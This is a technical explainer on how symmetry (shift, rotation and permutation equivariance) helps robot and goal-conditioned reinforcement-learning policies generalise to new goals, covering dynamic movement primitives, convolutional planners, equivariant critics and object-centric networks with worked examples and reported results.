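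Positions enter the equations of a dynamic movement primitive only through the differences g − y and g − y₀. Moving the start and the goal by the same amount therefore moves the whole trajectory by that amount, as *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini, 2019) points out, so one demonstration is enough for every such shift.

Because the learned force is multiplied by g − y₀, substituting y = y₀ + (g − y₀)r for the path cancels that factor from every term and leaves an equation for r alone. The shape r is therefore the same for every goal, and a new path is the demonstrated one scaled by the ratio of the new displacement to the old.

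For example, suppose a person demonstrates moving a cup 40 cm sideways onto a coaster 1 cm higher than the table, lifting it 5 cm on the way. If the new goal is a step 10 cm high, the vertical displacement is ten times that of the demonstration, so the learned force is ten times as strong.

| Goal height minus start height | Scale factor | Vertical movement on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m (demonstrated) | 1 | 5 cm up |
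| 0.1 m | 10 | 50 cm up |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| −0.01 m | −1 | 5 cm down |

The robot would swing the cup half a metre into the air to reach a step 10 cm high. If the goal were level with the start, the robot would drag the cup across the table, and if the goal were 1 cm below the start, it would try to push the cup 5 cm below the start. Vertical accelerations grow by the same factor as the path, so they can exceed the robot's limits. *Dynamic via-points and improved spatial generalization for online trajectory planning* (2022) simulates a demonstration whose goal is close to its start, and shrinks the resulting path by a factor of 400 to fit it on the graph.

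The survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the direction of the axes, because the equations scale each coordinate separately. With horizontal and vertical axes, raising the cup's goal from 1 to 10 cm multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1 and the vertical coordinate by 10. Tilting the axes by 45° leaves the physical task unchanged, but the factors become about 1.22 and 0.77, and the huge lift disappears.

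In 2009, Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues, in *Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation*, published a repair that removes the factor from the learned force. The new equation is

τv̇ = K(g − y) − Dv − K(g − y₀)p + K p F(p),

where v = τẏ and the constants K and D set the spring and the damping. The third term cancels the spring's pull at the start, so the hand does not jump towards a distant goal. Positions still appear only as differences, so the equation keeps its shift symmetry.

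Because the new equation is linear in y, the path to a new goal is the demonstrated path plus a smooth correction that grows from zero to the change in displacement. For the 10 cm step, the correction reaches 9 cm, so the cup never rises more than 14 cm above its start. For a goal 1 cm below the start, the correction is at most 2 cm downwards, so the cup is still at least 3 cm above its start at the point where the demonstrated lift peaked. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new equation on a robot arm that learned to place a cup from one demonstration. The arm placed the cup at new targets and adjusted when the target moved while the arm was in motion, although they report no success rates.

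Some tasks need the scaling factor that the repair removes. Ijspeert and colleagues recorded a handwritten letter "a" and moved its end point. With the scaling factor, a distant end point produced a larger "a" of the same shape. Without it, a small move made little difference, but a large one stretched the letter until it looked almost like a "u". A letter should grow with the distance between its ends, but a lift over a table should not, and a single demonstration doesn't show which rule applies.

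Ginesi and colleagues restored the scaling by rotating and enlarging the demonstrated path so that the line from its start to its goal matches the new one. The enlargement depends on the total distance, not on individual coordinates. For the cup and the 10 cm step, the path grows by only 3%, and the lift leans about 13° from the vertical. But if the goal were directly above the start, the lift would become a sideways swing. Rotation suits handwriting on a flat tablet better than lifting, because gravity makes the vertical direction special. The method also fails when the start and goal coincide, because there is no line to rotate.

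### Convolution on maps and images

These methods need numerical positions, which a robot with only a camera does not have. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, trained a network E to extract positions from images. For each recorded step, they required the output to change by exactly the hand's movement a, so that E(s′) = E(s) + a. Six trajectories totalling 1,741 steps were enough for the outputs to reproduce the layout of the robot's workspace. The researchers used these positions to steer a robot back to familiar states after a disturbance, and did not test new goals. In principle, a policy could take the difference between the encoded goal and the encoded state as its input.

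Convolution avoids the need for explicit positions. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, over a grid. At each cell it multiplies the nearby values by the weights and adds the results. Along a single row, the output at cell i is

out(i) = Σ w(k) in(i + k),

where k runs over a few steps to either side. The weight w(k) depends on how far away a neighbour is, but not on i, so the layer does the same calculation everywhere. If the input moves ten cells to the right, so does the output. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation*, derive the same rule for the continuous plane. A general layer has a weight for every pair of positions, and requiring shift symmetry leaves only weights that depend on the difference between the two positions. In effect, convolution applies a relative encoding from every cell at once.

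Value iteration networks, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, use translation equivariance to plan on maps. The network receives a map of walls and free cells, plus a second grid with a 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It then repeatedly applies a learned version of the Bellman update. In each update, a convolution combines the values of neighbouring cells, and taking the maximum selects the best move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal cell might have a value of 1, its neighbours 0.9 and the cells beyond them 0.81. When the goal moves, the pattern of values moves with it and adjusts to the walls around the new location.

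Moving the goal on a fixed map leaves the walls in place, so it does not shift the whole scene. The network can still plan a path to the new goal because each update depends only on a cell and its neighbours. If it has learned the right update for every local arrangement of walls and free space, it can plan to goals anywhere on the map, and on new maps made of the same arrangements. The number of repetitions limits how far away the goal can be. With a filter that reaches one cell in each direction, information about the goal travels one cell per repetition, so after 20 repetitions none has reached an agent 30 cells away. The designer can run more repetitions on a larger map, since every repetition uses the same weights.

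Zhao, Li and colleagues adapted this design to networks of points scattered over a plane, where an ordinary grid filter does not fit. They obtained shift symmetry by giving the network the difference between neighbouring points' positions instead of the two absolute positions. This raised success from 63% to 70% on random graphs of 128 points and from 55% to 58% on graphs of 256 points. On mazes of 27 by 27 cells, average success rose from 56% to 72%, but results varied by more than 30 percentage points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They placed test goals at random over the whole map and did not hold out a region. The fully symmetric version, which also includes rotations and reflections, did transfer better than less symmetric ones from graphs of 225 points to larger graphs.

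A robot can also use convolution to choose where to place an object. Transporter Networks, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2020, work on an overhead view of a table. The network first chooses a place to pick up an object, then cuts out the features around that point, slides them over the rest of the view, and places the object where they match best. Because the output is a score for every location, the chosen location moves with the target. The network can also handle one object moving while another stays still, as in the mug task, to the extent that each score depends only on nearby parts of the view.

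As with rotations, this depends on the overhead view, because in an angled view a shift on the table is no longer a shift in the image.

### How image borders reveal position

Even with a perfect overhead view, an ordinary convolutional network is not exactly translation-equivariant. A filter at the edge of the grid has no cells to read on one side, and most networks pad the gap with zeros, which mark where the border is.

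A row of seven cells that all contain 1 shows how far the effect spreads. The filter adds each cell to its two neighbours, and we apply it three times.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

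The input contains no information about position, but after three layers each value identifies the cell's distance from the nearest border. An asymmetric filter would also distinguish left from right. Kayhan and van Gemert showed in 2020 that image networks can learn to use such border effects to detect an object's absolute location, even far from the edge of the picture. A policy can then repeat the mistake from the corridor example. If every training goal lies in the left half of the picture, the network may learn to respond to the left half instead of to the goal.

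The right remedy depends on the edges of the world. In a world whose opposite edges join, like the gridworld of van der Pol and colleagues, the filter can wrap around too. On an ordinary map, the designer can discard the cells that the padding has affected. Each layer in the example spoils one more cell at each end, so after three layers only the middle cell of the seven remains. This loss matters less if the map has a large margin around it. If the edge of the map is a real wall, the designer can draw the wall in the input so that the network doesn't have to rely on the padding to detect it.

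Later layers can also break the symmetry. Many networks shrink an image by keeping only every second cell, which preserves the symmetry for shifts by an even number of cells but not an odd number. Others finish by turning the grid into a list and giving each cell its own weight. If a cell never contained a goal in training, its weight was never trained to respond to a goal there, however symmetric the earlier layers are. Keeping the output as a grid of scores avoids that problem, because all locations share the same weights up to the final choice.

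## Rotation-equivariant networks

A rotation-equivariant layer applies the same weights in every direction, just as a convolutional layer applies them at every position. A network that has learned to push a block east therefore already has the weights to push one north.

### Building one layer

Suppose a layer takes a two-dimensional vector, such as the displacement from a gripper to a block on a table, and returns four numbers. Without restrictions, the layer has eight weights, two for each output. We want a quarter-turn of the vector to shift the four numbers one place along the list, with the last number moving to the front.

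An anticlockwise quarter-turn changes (x, y) into (−y, x). Once the first output has the weights (a, b), the condition fixes the others, which must use the same pair turned once, twice and three times:

output 1 = ax + by

output 2 = −bx + ay

output 3 = −ax − by

output 4 = bx − ay.

Only a and b remain free, so the layer has two weights instead of eight. If a is 2 and b is 1, the layer turns the arrow (3, 1) into the list (7, −1, −7, 1). After a quarter-turn the arrow is (−1, 3), and the layer gives (1, 7, −1, −7), which is the same list shifted right by one place, with the last number moved to the front.

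Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero. This step treats every number the same way, so it preserves the shift. The two lists become (7, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 7, 0, 0).

A second layer can turn these four numbers into four new ones. To preserve the shift, each output must weight its inputs by how many places away they are around the ring, which takes 4 weights instead of 16. Convolution follows the same rule, with a row of cells instead of a ring of directions. The last layer converts the list back into a movement, again using rotated copies of one pair of weights. A turn should not affect the height of the movement or the opening of the gripper, so the layer gives all four numbers the same weight for those outputs.

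For the eight rotations by multiples of 45°, each list has eight entries. Wang and colleagues use the mathematical term "regular representation" for a list that shifts this way. For camera images, the layer applies each filter in all eight directions and stores one map of results per direction. Rotating the image then rotates every map and moves the maps along the list. This is exact only for multiples of 90°, because a 45° turn doesn't line up square pixels with the original grid.

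Other designs are equivariant to rotation by any angle. For example, each hidden unit can hold a vector instead of a number, and each layer can form weighted sums of these vectors, so rotating all the inputs rotates all the outputs by the same angle. The network in Wang's paper on exact equivariance has this symmetry, and it was as accurate at unseen orientations as at trained ones.

### An invariant critic

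Many reinforcement learning agents train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. In a group-invariant task, the actor should be equivariant and the critic invariant, to match the optimal policy and value function.

Tangri and colleagues built such a critic for contrastive reinforcement learning, the method of *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One encoder, φ, turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for the goal. The critic's score is their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

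f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g).

Training raises the score when g is a state the agent reached later in the same episode, and lowers it when g comes from a randomly chosen episode. A high score then means the action is likely to lead to the goal, and nobody has to write a reward function.

If both encoders are equivariant, rotating the whole scene shifts both lists by the same number of places. The same pairs of entries are still multiplied together, so the inner product does not change. The table shows this for the state-action list from the example above and a goal list of (2, 1, 0, 0). Its last column shows pooling, a common alternative that first reduces each list to a single number, here its largest entry.

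| | State-action list | Goal list | Inner product | Product of largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | (7, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |
| Whole scene turned by 90° | (1, 7, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 14 | 14 |
| Only the goal turned by 90° | (7, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 14 |

Both scores stay the same when the whole scene turns, but the pooled score also stays the same when only the goal turns, so that critic gives the same score to a push towards the goal and a push at right angles to it. Tangri and colleagues compared the two critics on several simulated tasks, giving both the same ordinary actor so that only the critic differed. The critic with full lists learned from much less data.

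Wang and colleagues had met a similar problem. They prove that a linear layer that takes two such lists and returns one invariant number can only add up each list and combine the two sums, so it too ignores the angle between them. The inner product avoids this because it multiplies entries of one list by entries of the other. Wang and colleagues' critic avoids it by mixing the state and the action in nonlinear layers before taking the largest entry. Pooling does harm when it comes before the comparison, but here the relative direction has already influenced the numbers being pooled.

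### Training at one orientation

Wang and colleagues tested whether an equivariant agent can handle orientations it has never trained on. In one task a simulated robot pulls a drawer open, and in another it pulls one block into contact with a second. During training the drawer always faced the same way and the two blocks always had the same relative orientation, but in the test these orientations were random. The researchers also trained the agent without the rotated copies of the data that they used in other experiments, so the network's structure was the only source of rotation symmetry.

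The agent did not receive a goal as a separate input, so the drawer's direction served as the goal by determining which way the robot had to pull. All the agents also had expert demonstrations to learn from. The equivariant agent succeeded at random orientations. None of the ordinary convolutional networks did, although they had about as many weights (2.6 million against 2.3 million).

The robot received the scene as a depth image centred on the gripper, with each pixel recording distance instead of colour. Moving the gripper and the drawer together therefore left the image unchanged, as with the relative encodings described earlier, so the network only had to handle rotation.

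The symmetry does not guarantee all of this success. The network was equivariant to eight rotations, and a drawer at a random angle almost never exactly matches one of the eight rotated copies of the training orientation. It can be up to 22.5° from the nearest copy, and the network has to handle that difference by ordinary generalisation.

Even small rotations can sharply reduce a robot policy's success. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Rotating the objects and the robot's hand by 10° reduced the success rate of an ordinary policy from 83.4% to 25.0%, and that of the fully equivariant version from 98.0% to 54.4%. The equivariant policy kept a larger share of its performance but still lost almost half. The cameras did not rotate with the scene, so the images probably did not change as the symmetry assumes, which may explain part of the drop.

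Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which the orientation was the same in training and testing. The equivariant agent's advantage was smaller, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from handling variation in orientation. Making only the actor equivariant worked better than making only the critic equivariant in five of six experiments, and making both equivariant always worked best.

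### Training on goals in one quadrant

Tangri and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of out-of-range goals, because their agents receive the goal as an input. In FetchPush, a simulated arm pushes a block to a target on a table. In FetchPickAndPlace, it grasps the block and carries it to a target that may be in the air. Training targets lay in one quadrant of a square workspace, while test targets could be anywhere in it, so about three-quarters of the test targets fell outside the training quadrant.

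The equivariant agent did better than the plain contrastive agent on both tasks, and its results varied less between runs. But both agents did worse than when they had trained on targets from the whole square. The comparison uses three runs per agent, and the researchers report one score for the whole square instead of a score for each quadrant.

The test targets were never commanded during training, but the plain agent may still have trained on similar goals, which would have made the test easier for it than the restriction suggests. The critic learns from states the agent has reached, and the actor trains on goals drawn at random from stored states. Since the block could start anywhere in the square, those goals could include block positions outside the training quadrant.

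In their other experiments, Tangri and colleagues drew training and test goals from the same region, so the results show how well the agents learn but don't measure transfer to new regions. The clearest numbers come from offline training, in which the agents learned only from episodes previously collected by an equivariant agent. These episodes were deliberately imperfect. The table gives the share of successful trials, averaged over four runs.

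| Task | Recorded episodes | Equivariant | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FetchReach (move the hand to a point) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| FetchReach | 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| FetchPush | 10 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| FetchPush | 50 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| SawyerPush (push with a different arm) | 10 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| SawyerPush | 50 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The equivariant agent outperformed the other agent in every comparison, but its lead narrowed as the number of episodes grew. On FetchReach, five extra episodes reduced the lead from 33 percentage points to 7. For each run, the researchers reported the best version of the network found during training, so the results in both columns are probably somewhat better than a user would get.

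Tangri and colleagues found that agents with 4, 8 and 16 built-in rotations performed about equally well on their tasks. Wang and colleagues, whose objects started at random angles, found that 8 rotations generally worked better than 4, and 4 better than 2. Having more rotations is probably more useful when objects can face any direction than when a block always starts aligned with the table.

In one task, SawyerBin, the best agent used a plain network. The robot in this task moves a block from one bin to a goal in another, and the agent's critic measured the distance between the two lists instead of their inner product. Tangri and colleagues attribute the result to the small variation in goal position. If the goal bin is always in the same place, the agent never faces a rotated copy of the task, so constraining the weights has little benefit. With inner products, and also with camera images,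 the equivariant agent did better on SawyerBin too.

### Possible reasons for the loss

The loss in the quadrant test is puzzling. The eight built-in rotations include the quarter-turns, which carry goals from one quadrant into all four, so the coverage rule seems to imply that an equivariant agent would lose nothing. Tangri and colleagues do not explain the drop. The explanations below are inferences from the set-up, and no experiment has confirmed them.

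We can probably rule out the block's starting position. According to *Push*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulated task, the gripper starts at the centre of the square, and the block starts up to 15 cm away along each axis but at least 10 cm from the gripper. A quarter-turn about the centre leaves this region unchanged, so every combination of start and goal in the test has a rotated copy in training.

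That argument depends on the centre of rotation. The documented inputs give the positions of the gripper, the block and the goal in the room's coordinates, in which the gripper starts at about (1.34, 0.75) metres. A layer like the one built above rotates positions about (0, 0), roughly 1.5 metres from the gripper. A quarter-turn about that point would move the gripper's start to (−0.75, 1.34), far outside the workspace. Even the smallest built-in turn, 45°, would move it by more than a metre, and the square is only 30 cm wide. If the network received these coordinates unchanged, no rotated copy of a training goal would land in the test square, and the symmetry would guarantee nothing about the other quadrants.

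Tangri and colleagues treat positions as quantities that rotate, but do not specify the centre of rotation. Subtracting the gripper's starting position from every position would put the centre in the right place. Measuring the positions of the block and the goal from the gripper's current position would also work, and would add symmetry under shifts.

Even when the rotation is about the right centre, the robot's base stays fixed at (0.405, 0.48), so the nearest corner of the square is about 0.80 metres from the base and the farthest about 1.16 metres. If the arm follows commands less accurately when stretched out, the same push will work better in some quadrants than in others.

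The gripper's two fingers add another asymmetry. The Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* describes a task in which the agent can move the hand and open or close the fingers but cannot turn the hand. It therefore cannot rotate a successful grasp by a quarter-turn, which would require the fingers to close along the other axis. An approach that is 2 cm off may still work if the error lies along the gap between the fingers, but fail if it lies across the gap. A half-turn avoids this problem because it leaves the fingers on the same line.

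Separate scores for the four quadrants would help to tell these explanations apart. If the fingers were responsible, the agent would do worse in the two quadrants next to the training quadrant but not in the opposite one. A wrong centre of rotation would affect all three.

The training method could also contribute. It lowers the critic's score for unlikely goals by pairing a state from one episode with a state from another. If the training targets fill the whole square, many of these pairs have the block on one side and the unlikely goal on the other. With targets in one quadrant, more of the blocks end up close together, so such pairs are rarer. The critic's invariance cannot make up for the missing pairs, because it applies only when both states rotate by the same angle, which preserves the distance between them. The agent may therefore learn a less accurate critic even if the task is perfectly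 symmetric.

### Planning in rotated mazes

MuZero, a game-playing agent, learns a model of its environment and searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one, rather than using a network's output directly. In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) asked whether this search would preserve the symmetry of the networks it relies on.

They proved that it does. The search counts how often it has tried each move and estimates how good the move is. These numbers all start at zero, so they match in the original and the rotated maze. If they match after some number of updates, the search selects corresponding moves next, the networks return corresponding predictions, and the numbers match again after the next update. By induction they match throughout. The program has to choose at random between equally good moves, because a fixed preference for north, for example,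 would break the symmetry.

Their encoder also makes an ordinary network equivariant without changing its layers. It passes four copies of the maze, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, through the same network and stores the four results in order. Rotating the maze by any of these angles changes only the order of the results. The value network then adds up contributions from all four, so the total stays the same.

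Deac and colleagues trained agents on five mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on the same mazes, on rotated versions and on different mazes. The equivariant agent earned the same average reward on the rotated mazes as on the originals, while standard MuZero's reward dropped sharply. Replacing only the equivariant agent's encoder with a non-equivariant one reduced its performance to the level of standard MuZero, but replacing its policy network made little difference.

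The equivariant agent also did better on the different mazes, which are not rotations of any training maze. The coverage rule does not apply to them, so the symmetry must have helped indirectly. One likely reason is that an equivariant network learns roughly as much from five mazes as an ordinary one would from all four rotations of each, or twenty mazes. In line with this, the gap between the agents shrank when Deac and colleagues used at least 20 times as many training mazes.

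They found a similar advantage in Chaser, a more complex game with larger mazes, after training on 500 mazes. The equivariant agent in that experiment was only partly symmetric because it had an ordinary policy network.

### Skills that rotate with the goal

An agent can also learn a set of movements before anyone gives it a goal. In unsupervised skill discovery, the policy receives the state and a list of numbers z, and different values of z produce different behaviours, called skills. Later, a second policy reaches goals by choosing a skill every few steps.

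Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, built rotation into this process. An equivariant network φ describes each state by a few numbers, and during the first stage the agent earns the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

for moving from state s to s′. The reward is high when the change in φ points in the direction of z. In the simplest case φ resembles a position on the floor, so z = (1, 0) rewards walking east and z = (0, 1) rewards walking north. Turning both states and z together does not change the reward. An equivariant policy that has learned the eastward skill therefore performs the northward one when it receives the turned z.

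Chang and colleagues also proved that the symmetry holds in the second stage. If the environment is symmetric and the skills are equivariant, running a skill for a fixed number of steps from a turned state, with a turned z, leads to the turned outcome with the same probability. If the goal reward is also invariant, choosing skills is a group-invariant task, so the coverage rule applies to the second policy as well. That policy must be equivariant too, because otherwise it may not select the turned skill for a turned goal.

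Chang and colleagues compared their method with METRA, an earlier skill-discovery method that does not use symmetry, on two simulated four-legged robots. The symmetry was quarter-turns for the first robot, Ant, and left-right reflection for the second, which used camera images. They ran 48 randomly chosen skills on each robot and measured how much of the floor it visited. The skills from their method covered more ground on both robots, while METRA often learned clusters of skills that differed only slightly in direction. Their method's skills also led to higher rewards in goal-reaching tasks, after less training.

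The researchers did not hold out any directions when they trained the second policy on goals, so these results do not measure transfer to untrained goals. In a smaller demonstration that comes closer to testing this, they gave the quadruped two mirror-image goals, and the second policy chose nearly mirrored skills for its first two decisions. The choices had begun to diverge by the third decision, which the researchers attribute to small asymmetries that build up as the robot moves, for instance when it rolls over.

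Chang and colleagues adjusted the experiments to keep the symmetry intact. In METRA's version of the quadruped task, the floor's colour changes with position so that the robot can tell where it is, but a reflected scene would have the wrong colours. They repainted the floor so that its colour depended only on the distance from the centre. For Ant, they skipped the usual rescaling of each input by its average and spread, because it treats the two horizontal axes differently, which distorts rotations. This made their Ant results vary more between runs.

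## Permutation-equivariant networks and new arrangements of objects

A robot that has learned to put a red block on the left target and a blue block on the right one should also succeed when the blocks swap positions and targets. This change belongs to the group of permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Shifting or rotating the table can't produce it, because the occupied positions stay the same and only the blocks in them differ.

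Suppose a table X has one row for each object, and P reorders the rows. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) defines a function f as permutation-equivariant if f(PX) = P f(X), and permutation-invariant if f(PX) = f(X). Which property a policy needs depends on its output. A team of robots needs one action per robot, so reordering the robots should reorder the actions to match. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses equivariance for teams whose members are interchangeable. A single arm that moves several blocks produces one action, which should stay the same however we list the blocks, so its policy should be invariant.

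An ordinary network joins the rows into one long list and has separate weights for each position in that list, so what it learns about pushing the first block may not carry over to the second.

### Sums, attention and graphs

The simplest equivariant layer takes one number per object and returns one number per object. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that such a layer is equivariant exactly when every object has the same weight on its own output and all the weights between different objects are equal. This gives

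output i = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

With λ = 3 and γ = 1, the inputs (1, 4, 2) add up to 7, so the outputs are (10, 19, 13). Swapping the first two inputs leaves the sum at 7 and gives (19, 10, 13). The layer has two free weights instead of nine. If each object has several features, two matrices replace λ and γ.

Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, turned this idea into a goal-conditioned policy for a robot arm. For each object they combine the arm's state u, the object's state eᵢ and the object's target gᵢ into one row yᵢ. The policy is

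π(s, g) = ρ(φ(y₁) + φ(y₂) + … + φ(yₙ)),

where φ and ρ are ordinary networks. The same φ processes every row, and ρ turns the sum into an action. Each object shares a row with its target, so the policy can tell which target belongs to which object.

The sum merges all the objects before ρ can compare them, but attention compares them earlier. It uses the same weights for every object to compute three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The output for an object is a weighted average of all the values, with more weight on objects whose keys match its query. This average does not depend on the order of the objects. Language models usually add a code for each item's place in the list. Zhou and colleagues leave it out because it would break the symmetry, but they keep each object's physical location in its description.

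A graph network has a node for each object and an edge for each pair. One shared network computes a message for every edge, each node combines its incoming messages, and a second shared network updates the node. Reordering the objects only reorders the nodes and edges. Edges are also convenient for storing goals about pairs, such as "A on top of B".

### Three blocks and six assignments

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the dynamics and rewards do not depend on the order of the object-target pairs, neither do the optimal value and the optimal action. The optimal policy π therefore satisfies π(σs, σg) = π(s, g), where the same permutation σ reorders the objects and their targets.

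Some tasks have a larger symmetry because any object may fill any target. *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance* (McClellan, Haghani and colleagues, 2024) uses one such task, simple spread, in some of its experiments. In this standard test, three agents must spread out over three targets. The reward depends on the distance from each target to the nearest agent, so it doesn't matter which agent goes to which target. For an arm with a similar reward, the condition becomes π(σs, τg) = π(s, g), where τ permutes the targets independently of σ. A designer can satisfy it by summing over the objects and the targets separately. *A Feedforward Unitary Equivariant Neural Network* (2022) describes the general form, in which a network's inputs fall into two parts, each with its own permutations.

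Suppose three identical blocks start in a row, 10 cm apart, with A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. Targets 1, 2 and 3 lie directly opposite them, 30 cm away. In training, the arm always moves A to target 1, B to target 2 and C to target 3. The table lists all six ways of assigning the blocks to the targets.

| Targets for A, B, C | Reordering blocks together with their targets | Reordering blocks and targets separately |
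|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (trained) | covered | covered |
| 2, 1, 3 | only if A and B swap starts | covered |
| 3, 2, 1 | only if A and C swap starts | covered |
| 1, 3, 2 | only if B and C swap starts | covered |
| 2, 3, 1 | only if A starts in the middle, B on the right, C on the left | covered |
| 3, 1, 2 | only if A starts on the right, B on the left, C in the middle | covered |

Every case in the middle column consists of the same three straight trips, made by different blocks. If the blocks start from their original positions, A must travel about 31.6 cm diagonally to reach target 2, and relabelling the blocks cannot turn a straight trip into a diagonal one.

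Separate reordering covers all six assignments because it treats them as the same task. The arm still makes the three straight trips and fills every target, but a user cannot ask for A to go on target 2.

Neither symmetry covers new positions or distances. If we move the targets back to 40 cm, all the trips become longer than any in training, and reordering cannot help. To handle a shifted copy of the whole scene, the network would need another symmetry, such as the one that relative coordinates provide.

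Permutations also cover only a small share of the new combinations. Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) point out in *EC-Diffuser* that n objects, each with m possible goals, have mⁿ goal arrangements. With three objects and ten possible goals for each, there are 1,000 arrangements, but relabelling the objects links any one combination of starts and goals to at most five others.

A policy can reach many of the remaining arrangements by moving one block at a time, if it has practised each move separately. This works when the other blocks hardly affect the one being moved, a condition that permutation symmetry does not imply.

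### Held-out arrangements

Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, tested arrangements that could not be produced by relabelling the blocks. A simulated arm worked with five blocks throughout. Each goal specified the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about which blocks were close together and which were directly on top of others. About 75,000 combinations of answers were physically possible.

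The researchers held out whole types of arrangement, such as all 60 ways of choosing and ordering three of the five blocks in a stack. They also discarded every episode in which a held-out arrangement occurred, even by accident, so that hindsight relabelling could not reintroduce it. Since the held-out sets included every version of an arrangement with the objects relabelled, the coverage rule guarantees nothing here. The table gives the share of successful trials, averaged over five runs.

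| Held-out arrangements | Full graph network | Interaction network | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar structures at once | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pyramids of three blocks | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Stacks of three blocks | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the agents had built each structure separately and could build one after the other. In the other rows, they had to build new structures, and success varied much more between networks. All three networks have the same permutation symmetry, so the differences must come from something else.

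The relation network computes messages for pairs of blocks but skips the step that updates each block from all its messages. Akakzia and Sigaud suggest that this design suits a stack, which consists of two separate "on top of" relations, but not a pyramid, where the top block needs two supports close together. The interaction network differs from the full network only in that its messages omit the robot's state. The researchers attribute the full network's poor result on stacks to overfitting.

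An ordinary network with about as many weights never learned the training goals, so the experiment could not test how well such a network transfers. Zhou and colleagues compared an attention policy with an ordinary network after training them to push two cubes to targets and, separately, to stack one cube on another. In the test, the arm had to push one cube into place and then stack the other on top. The attention policy succeeded in 60% of trials and the ordinary network in 5%, although the ordinary network had succeeded in more than 35% of trials on each training task.

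More recent work uses images and larger sets of recorded data. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents offline to move three cubes between random positions. With the same learning algorithm, an attention network over objects succeeded in 51.5% of trials and an ordinary network in 34.3%. With camera images, the success rates were 25% and 0%.

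They then added a second network that proposes intermediate goals, which raised the success rate to 82.5% with exact positions and 64.3% with images. With exact positions, each intermediate goal moved an average of only 1.36 of the three cubes, so the system was mostly solving one-cube problems. A version that produced a single averaged proposal moved nearly all three cubes at once and succeeded less often. The tests drew starts and goals from the same range as training, so they measure how well the agents handle many combinations but don't test new regions.

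Qi and colleagues tested new combinations of goals with three T-shaped blocks, which the arm had to turn to the orientations shown in a goal image. In training, each block had its own colour and target orientation. In the test, two or all three blocks shared a colour and a target. The average error was about 45°, compared with 47° in training and roughly 90° for a policy that acts at random. The policy therefore did no worse on the new combinations than on familiar ones, but it was inaccurate on both.

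### Teams that start on the other side

McClellan and colleagues tested new starting positions in simulated StarCraft II battles, with five units on each side. The units started only on the left of the map in training, and on the right in one of the tests. The researchers compared an ordinary network, a plain graph network and a graph network that is also equivariant to rotations and reflections. The table shows the share of battles won from the left and then from the right, for each of the game's three factions.

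| Network | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with rotations and reflections | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.32 |
| Plain graph network | 0.51 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.07 |
| Ordinary network | 0.33 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.17 | 0.21 → 0.05 |

The plain graph network is permutation-equivariant too, but it lost most of its battles from the right. Reordering five units on the left leaves them on the left, as in the three-block example. A reflection or a half-turn moves them to the right, so the networks with those symmetries kept nearly all their success. With the Zerg faction, the plain graph network did better than those networks from the trained side and much worse from the other.

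The rotation symmetry comes from layers that form weighted sums of vectors, as described earlier. Here the vectors are each unit's coordinates uᵢ and the differences uᵢ − uⱼ, and the weights depend only on distances and on features that rotation leaves unchanged.

An earlier design, which was also equivariant to shifts, added the weighted differences to uᵢ. Before training, its output was close to the unit's own position, so a unit at (2, 0) trying to reach the origin tended to move farther away. McClellan and colleagues multiply uᵢ by a learned factor that averages about zero at the start of training. This gives up shift equivariance, but that property made the output shift with the inputs, which suits destinations rather than the displacements used as actions here.

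### Objects that are not interchangeable

Reordering assumes that the objects are interchangeable. If A is much heavier than B, the push that moves B 30 cm may barely move A. A gripper may need different grasps for a mug and a plate.

A required stacking order breaks only the larger symmetry of reordering blocks and targets separately. If the red block must sit on the blue one, swapping their targets gives a different tower. We can still reorder the blocks together with their targets, provided the blocks are otherwise identical.

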